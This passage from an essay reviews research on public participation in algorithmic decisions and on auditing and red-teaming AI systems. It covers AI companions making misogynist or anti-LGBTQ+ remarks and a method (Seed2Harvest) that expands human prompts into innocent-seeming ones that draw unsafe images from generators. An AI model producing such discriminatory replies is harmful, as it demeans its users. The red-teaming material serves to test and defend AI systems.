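In the survey of Allegheny County residents by Lin and colleagues, 65% worried that the public would have too little involvement in creating and maintaining public algorithms. Only 37% approved of their use in social services, compared with 71% in transport. Non-white respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to object strongly. Most of the survey team, including Shen, returned to public participation in governing local algorithms in *From Margins to the Table* (Eslami, Fox and colleagues, 2025).

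Local experts have also recommended more participation. A task force at Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, advised governments to involve the public from the earliest plans for an algorithm, and to involve them more when the risks are higher. In *Gear Shift*, Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) also stress participation before a government buys the technology, while it can still decide not to.

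But an agency can hold hearings, appoint an advisory board and then do what it had already planned. Mona Sloane and others warn of this "participation washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and Data & Society (2023) summarises the worry as participation becoming a veneer over conditions that were already harmful. Sloane and her co-authors also object that people often improve AI systems without pay or credit. On this view, a badly designed consultation can be worse than none, because the agency gets free advice and can say afterwards that the community agreed.

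In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why this keeps happening even when officials mean well. Agencies record participation in formats they can process, such as the number of meetings or a list of common concerns. Those formats have no place for the objection that a system should not exist. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and look for it in 22 documents about three public technologies.

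Since 2016, Allegheny County has used a tool to score families when somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena found that the external stakeholders in the county's process evaluation were professionals such as caseworkers, service providers, foundation staff and a judge. None of the documents showed the families themselves taking part.

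Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and the council renewed it in 2020 after residents had testified against it. A 2021 ordinance then required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology, but it exempted emergencies and let the police define them.

Oakland has gone further by making consultation a legal duty, which the county's six meetings did not do. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a citizens' privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission can't veto anything, and its nine volunteers have no full-time staff. A lawsuit also accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the commission had requested.

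Official documents are a limited source because they may leave out what a family said at a meeting. The theory is also hard to disprove, since Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland's partial success does not count against it. They argue that the trap has only moved to whether officials obey the law. Their comparison of the three places is more persuasive than the theory, and it suggests that participation needs legal force, staff and access to documents.

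Shen's papers address part of this criticism. Tang and colleagues cite Sloane's warning and say they do not regard community engagement as a panacea. They paid participants, and two people from local services helped design the study. They also urge governments to ask affected communities whether they need an AI system at all. Kuo and colleagues recommend using their comic strips before anyone builds the system, because developers who have already spent a lot of money tend to accept only small changes. Both studies recorded objections to ranking people at all, the kind of dissent that Pandey and Saxena say agencies leave out.

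This answers the complaints about unpaid work and narrow questions well, but it does not give anyone power over the county. Neither housing study gave participants authority to stop or change the algorithm, and neither reports that the county changed it. After the first study, some service providers asked the county for improvements. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have little ability to intervene in what they call "closed-door" decisions. The researchers told participants that they worked independently of the county, which probably helped people speak freely, but their independence also meant that the county had no obligation to respond. The New Jersey charity is in a stronger position, since it can presumably stop using a chatbot that does not help its clients.

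### Contesting a decision

Several of Shen's collaborators, though not Shen herself, organised a workshop on testing, auditing and contesting AI at CSCW 2023, a conference on how people use computers to work together. The organisers were Wesley Deng, Michelle Lam, Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Danaë Metaxa, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein. Testing and auditing produce evidence about how a system behaves, while contesting a decision means asking someone with authority to reverse it or to change the system that produced it. Many everyday audits end with a published finding that everyone ignores, but a working appeals process obliges someone to reply.

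The housing algorithm has partial versions of this. Workers can request priority for a person whose score seems too low, and the county holds regular case conferences where staff and service providers discuss what the algorithm has missed. Some evidence suggests that such human judgement matters. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study of Allegheny County's child welfare tool, by a team that included Holstein. It found a 20% disparity between the rates at which the algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation. The workers who made the final decisions reduced the disparity to 9%. If housing workers can correct errors equally well, it is a mistake to discourage them from doing so.

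Applicants find it much harder to appeal. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes housing assistance as difficult to navigate even before an algorithm adds to the complexity. Naveena Karusala, who worked on the research, told Harvard's engineering school that explaining a decision is not enough for people who have been refused a service. She recommends connecting them with intermediaries, such as caseworkers, who understand how the system makes decisions and can help people challenge them. Most homeless participants in Shen's studies reached the researchers through similar intermediaries, including service providers and local churches.

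The housing shortage also limits what appeals can do. When there are homes for fewer than half of the applicants, every person who moves up the list pushes somebody else down, and the person who loses out may be the one without a caseworker. An appeal can correct a wrong score, but in Allegheny County the government still decides whether emergency visits and jail bookings are the right measure of need and whether to provide more homes.

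## Testing generative AI at scale with human judgement

Twitter's users could audit its cropping software together because anyone could check a result by uploading the same picture. Generative AI is much harder to audit this way. A chatbot or image generator can answer the same prompt differently each time, its reply may depend on the earlier conversation, and often only one person sees it. A screenshot of an offensive reply shows only that it happened once. If other people type the same prompt and get something harmless, nobody knows whether the fault is common or rare.

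The outputs are also open-ended. A chatbot can insult someone in countless ways, and whether a sentence is an insult may depend on the story the chatbot and the user were telling.

### Correcting a companion in private

The problem is most extreme with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024), including Shen, studied what people do when a companion says something discriminatory. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media sites, such as Reddit, TikTok and the Chinese site Xiaohongshu. They then interviewed 20 people from six countries who had posted such complaints and tried to change a companion's behaviour. All 20 had used companions for more than six months, for at least five hours a week.

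Misogyny came up in 48 of the posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. Other posts concerned appearance, disability, race or income. One user asked a companion to listen and it refused, adding, "You're just a woman." That reply is objectionable without any comparison, but other cases depended on context. One participant who had chosen to chat with a "playboy" character thought the character's prejudices suited the role, and another wasn't sure whether to teach a character from Chinese history about gender equality. A tester who read only the offending sentence could not tell these cases apart.

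Participants explained the behaviour by seeing the companion as a machine with bad training data, a baby that other users had corrupted, or an actor playing a prejudiced part. They often held more than one of these views. Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies for correcting the behaviour.

| Strategy | What participants said about it |
|---|---|
| Delete part of the conversation, or regenerate or rewrite the reply | The problem often came back, and deletion could erase happy memories too |
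| Give the reply a low rating | One rating might do little, but many could help |
| Reason with the companion | Often lasted, but took patience |
| Speak gently to it | Could make the companion gentler over time |
| Express anger | Sometimes worked, but could leave the user upset |
| Change the character's settings | Made such statements less likely, though old conversations could still have an effect |
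| Step outside the story and ask it to stop | Brought a quick apology without changing the character |

These are impressions of short-term effects. Fan and colleagues did not measure whether the companions made fewer discriminatory statements afterwards. They describe a low rating as feedback that adjusts the model, but a rating only does that if the company trains on it, and they don't show that these companies do. One participant hoped that "good users" would improve the companion for everybody.

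Fan and colleagues argue that users have more power here than in ordinary AI training, where people supply feedback and developers decide what to do with it. Users do have more power over their own companions, but they have very little over the product. One participant spent a long time making a companion gentler and said it would still make discriminatory statements to a new account. Each user therefore has to fix the same fault, without pay, and the company may never hear about it. Two participants argued with their companions for hours, failed to change them and ended up distressed.

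Most of this looks to me like repair work that the developer should have done. Fan and colleagues warn that companies may use such efforts to avoid their own obligations, and that people with more technical knowledge or emotional resources may benefit most. They add that limiting or abandoning a system may sometimes be better than repairing it, especially when people depend on it. Yet they advise platforms to help users restore the relationship instead of leaving the app. This advice fits badly with their warning about dependence, and leaving is one of the few ways a single user can put pressure on a company.

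### Why companies struggle to use what users find

A company could spare its users this repetition by collecting what they notice and fixing the system for everyone. In user-engaged auditing, an organisation or researcher invites users to take part in an audit, with varying degrees of control. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had already tried user-engaged auditing through focus groups, crowdsourcing or buttons for reporting a bad output, and three had done so on their own initiative.

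They all found it hard to recruit the people they wanted, and half relied heavily on personal networks or existing users. One American company wanted Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between their countries, whose name is disputed, but it had few Asian employees and struggled to find such users. Another team tried to list the groups it should consult, but the combinations of identities multiplied until the team lost track of them.

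Payment was simple for fixed tasks, but not for open-ended exploration. One team considered rewarding people who gave plenty of good feedback, then dropped the idea because it could not define "good amounts" or "quality". It was also hard to decide how much instruction to give. Users without instructions misunderstood the task or left out details that developers needed, but too many instructions led them to look only for the faults that the company already had in mind.

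The reports were then hard to turn into decisions. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company can discard the answers of someone who always disagrees with everybody else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises a slur. Even so, all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. When one offered "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". The same practitioner could not get approval for studies with new marginalised communities without large-scale evidence, which did not exist because the company had never counted those people as users.

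Better tools would not remove every obstacle. Half of the practitioners worried about bad publicity, and eight said companies put some users' complaints before others'. One admitted that the business team would put a group from a major research institute ahead of a single user from a community college. Users who report privately may also give up publicity, their best means of pressure. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, where a company gets a fixed period to repair a flaw before the person who found it goes public. This is probably their most useful proposal, because it gives the company a reason to act. The practitioners' companies had staff who cared about the issue, and teams without such people presumably do less.

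### Comparing, reporting and discussing

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website, described in *WeAudit*, to address several of these difficulties. Shen is not an author, though her frequent collaborators Deng, Holstein and Eslami are. The site lets people test an image generator by entering two prompts and comparing the resulting pictures side by side. It also saves their search history, offers examples from expert audits and shows which topics other users have covered.

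A user who finds a problem fills in a structured report on what the pictures show, why that could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users can discuss the report in a forum, and a separate group checks whether it makes sense. The structure came partly from earlier sessions in which people sensed something was wrong with a picture but struggled to say what.

In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that is now old, and could then use the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which involved comparisons. One participant saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside clearer pictures of "Indian people". Seventeen students left 62 comments, and some preferred commenting on reports to writing them.

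The comparison tool helps people notice a difference, but they can't tell from it whether the difference is real. One student mentioned a set of six pictures. Even if a generator drew men and women equally often, about one in five sets of that size would have at least five pictures of the same sex. Establishing a bias would take many more pictures, as it did with Twitter's crops.

Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report said they could understand why its writer found the output harmful. This suggests that the reports were clear, but not that 80% of them were right. In a few cases, all the researchers understood a harm that most of the crowdworkers did not, perhaps because few of the crowdworkers belonged to the writer's group. A company that relies on majority voting can therefore miss the reports it most needs.

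The students' attention was also uneven. Of the tags they used to name an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported problems at a higher rate, but often by submitting close variations on those examples. The study had no comparison group with a plain interface, so it can't show how many of the discoveries were due to the website.

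Ten practitioners who reviewed the results liked the structured reports and could imagine using the system at work. Several thought forum comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first, and one said such comments predict what will attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues recognise that setting priorities this way serves the company's reputation more than the people harmed. They also found that students explored about five sets of prompts for every report, so a company that paid only for reports would leave most of the work unpaid.

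### What automated tests do better

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour to find its weaknesses. People can do this by hand, but a program can send a model thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them whenever the developer changes something. The number of prompts matters a great deal when outputs vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies, a person who tries 100 prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a program that sends 5,000 will almost certainly find it.

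Automated methods can be more effective than manual ones, as well as cheaper. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated methods succeeded more often on most of a series of set challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. Models have improved a lot since then, so that human advantage may have shrunk. But success on a set challenge is easy to score because the challenge has a definite answer, whereas sending more prompts won't settle whether a picture demeans the people in it.

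In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) accept much of the case for automation, granting that it costs less, covers more and spares people some exposure to harmful material. Shen co-wrote this short article for the magazine *Interactions* with three others. They are concerned about workers' proficiency and agency, and about whether automated tests can adapt to new contexts. These concerns seem reasonable. Someone who only approves a program's findings gets less practice at finding faults and has less say over what to look for.

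Zhang and colleagues want automation that supports human red teamers. They compare red teaming to content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from websites. Software already filters much of that material, but people still handle many of the hard cases. The article presents an argument without an experiment, so it does not establish how much human work a good test needs.

Shen and others took up that question at HEARTS, a workshop held in Barcelona on 14 April 2026 during CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) set out the workshop's two aims, which were to agree on principles for effective and humane red teaming and to find practical aids, such as libraries of test scenarios and ways to check automated judgements against those of experts. People could apply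 by answering a few questions, so that red teamers who had never written a research paper could join, though those accepted still had to travel to Barcelona.

### The people who read the output

Red teamers who succeed produce disturbing material and have to read it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) finds little research on the psychological effects of this work, but cites a study in which red teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar strains. Long exposure can cause lasting mental health symptoms and change what people believe about the world.

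Red teaming is also difficult because workers have to take an active part in the exchange and may have to play someone who wants to do harm. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares this with other professions that involve similar interactions. It proposes that employers present the work as part of a larger effort to protect people, give workers a routine for stepping out of the role after each session, and offer more secure employment. These safeguards are adapted from other jobs and have not yet been shown to help red teamers.

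This creates a problem for Shen's position, because if people who have lived with prejudice are best at noticing harms, a company that follows her advice will ask them to look at more of it. Deng, Shen and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and suggested that computational methods might reduce how often the most vulnerable groups have to take part. Concern for workers is therefore a reason to automate part of the job as well as to treat red teamers better. The case for automation is stronger if the software also reads some of the output, since a program that only writes prompts can leave people with more to judge.

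### Automating part of the judgement

Two projects from 2026, neither involving Shen, automated different parts of this testing. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) let community members set the standard for judging images and explored whether an AI model could apply it. They held hour-long online workshops with three groups, each of which discussed two objects from its own culture. Blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom discussed a guide cane and an electronic braille notetaker. Current and former residents of the Indian state of Kerala discussed a white and gold saree and a racing boat, and those from Tamil Nadu discussed a board game and a drum.

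The researchers turned what participants said into a rubric, or list of criteria, for each object. They then tested whether a model that can read text and images could use the rubric to score AI-generated pictures. If it can, a developer can apply the community's standard to any number of pictures from any new model without asking the participants again.

The drawback is that the scores depend on the judging model's training. A model trained mostly on Western pictures may not recognise a Keralan racing boat well enough to apply even an excellent rubric. Johnson and colleagues found several limitations in AI judges and advise developers to check whether automation is feasible before relying on it. People also lose the chance to object to faults that the rubric does not cover. The researchers, some of whom belonged to these communities, chose the objects, so participants decided what a good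 picture of a guide cane looks like but not whether canes should be tested.

In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) instead automated prompt writing. Their method, Seed2Harvest, looks for prompts that seem innocent but lead an image generator to produce something unsafe or biased. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, explains that prompts written by people are realistic but too few, while purely automated ones tend to be repetitive and mechanical. The team identified the strategies behind 3,748 human-written prompts and used those strategies to guide a system that turns each prompt into many new ones.

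Across three collections of prompts, the expanded sets covered about 20 times as many places and groups on average as the human prompts, and were about as effective at exposing faults. This large gain took little extra human work, and Quaye and colleagues' description of the method as amplifying human testers is fair when applied to the prompts. But the strategies all come from things people had already tried, so the method is likely to miss a weakness nobody has thought of. Mentioning a particular town in a prompt also does not involve anyone who lives there. Somebody still has to recognise that the resulting picture is wrong, and for that a developer would need something like Johnson and colleagues' rubrics.

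### Who supplies the scenarios

Evaluators have to decide which uses of AI to test before they write prompts or rubrics. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose a repeatable way to do this. The team, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon, includes Shen. They argue that evaluations are hard to compare partly because researchers rarely explain where their test scenarios came from. NIST is building a library of scenarios based on real uses in different industries.

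The process starts with a one-page worksheet covering the use of AI, the industry, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The researchers went through it with 17 experts from the American financial industry, including staff of some of the country's largest financial institutions. The experts supplied six uses: defending against cyberattacks, helping programmers, gathering evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos and supporting call centre staff.

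An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and short descriptions, then listed the users, benefits, risks and measures for each, and finally wrote a story about the system in use and an objective for red teamers. The team reviewed the output of each step before starting the next, to keep unrealistic ideas from becoming full scenarios. Two researchers checked all the scenarios, and the team also sought a final review from other experts in the industry.

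This division of labour is sensible, and it makes the origin of each test easy to trace. But all six uses were internal to the companies, and an outsider would most want somebody to test the customer-facing ones. The experts said their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers, and Choong and colleagues suggest the experts may have avoided customer-facing uses because these seemed riskier or because they were reluctant to discuss them.

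The worksheet includes people such as loan applicants, whom it calls "indirect users". In this project, however, industry experts and a language model described what might happen to them, and the researchers did not consult the applicants themselves. In Shen's work on homelessness, by contrast, people ranked by a score were asked what was wrong with it. A loan applicant might know, for instance, which errors in a credit memo are hardest to get corrected.

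Choong and colleagues have also written a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, including whether it is missing any perspectives, but they have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts. Nothing in the worksheet restricts it to professionals, but experts filled it in each time the team tried it, first in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, and then in finance.
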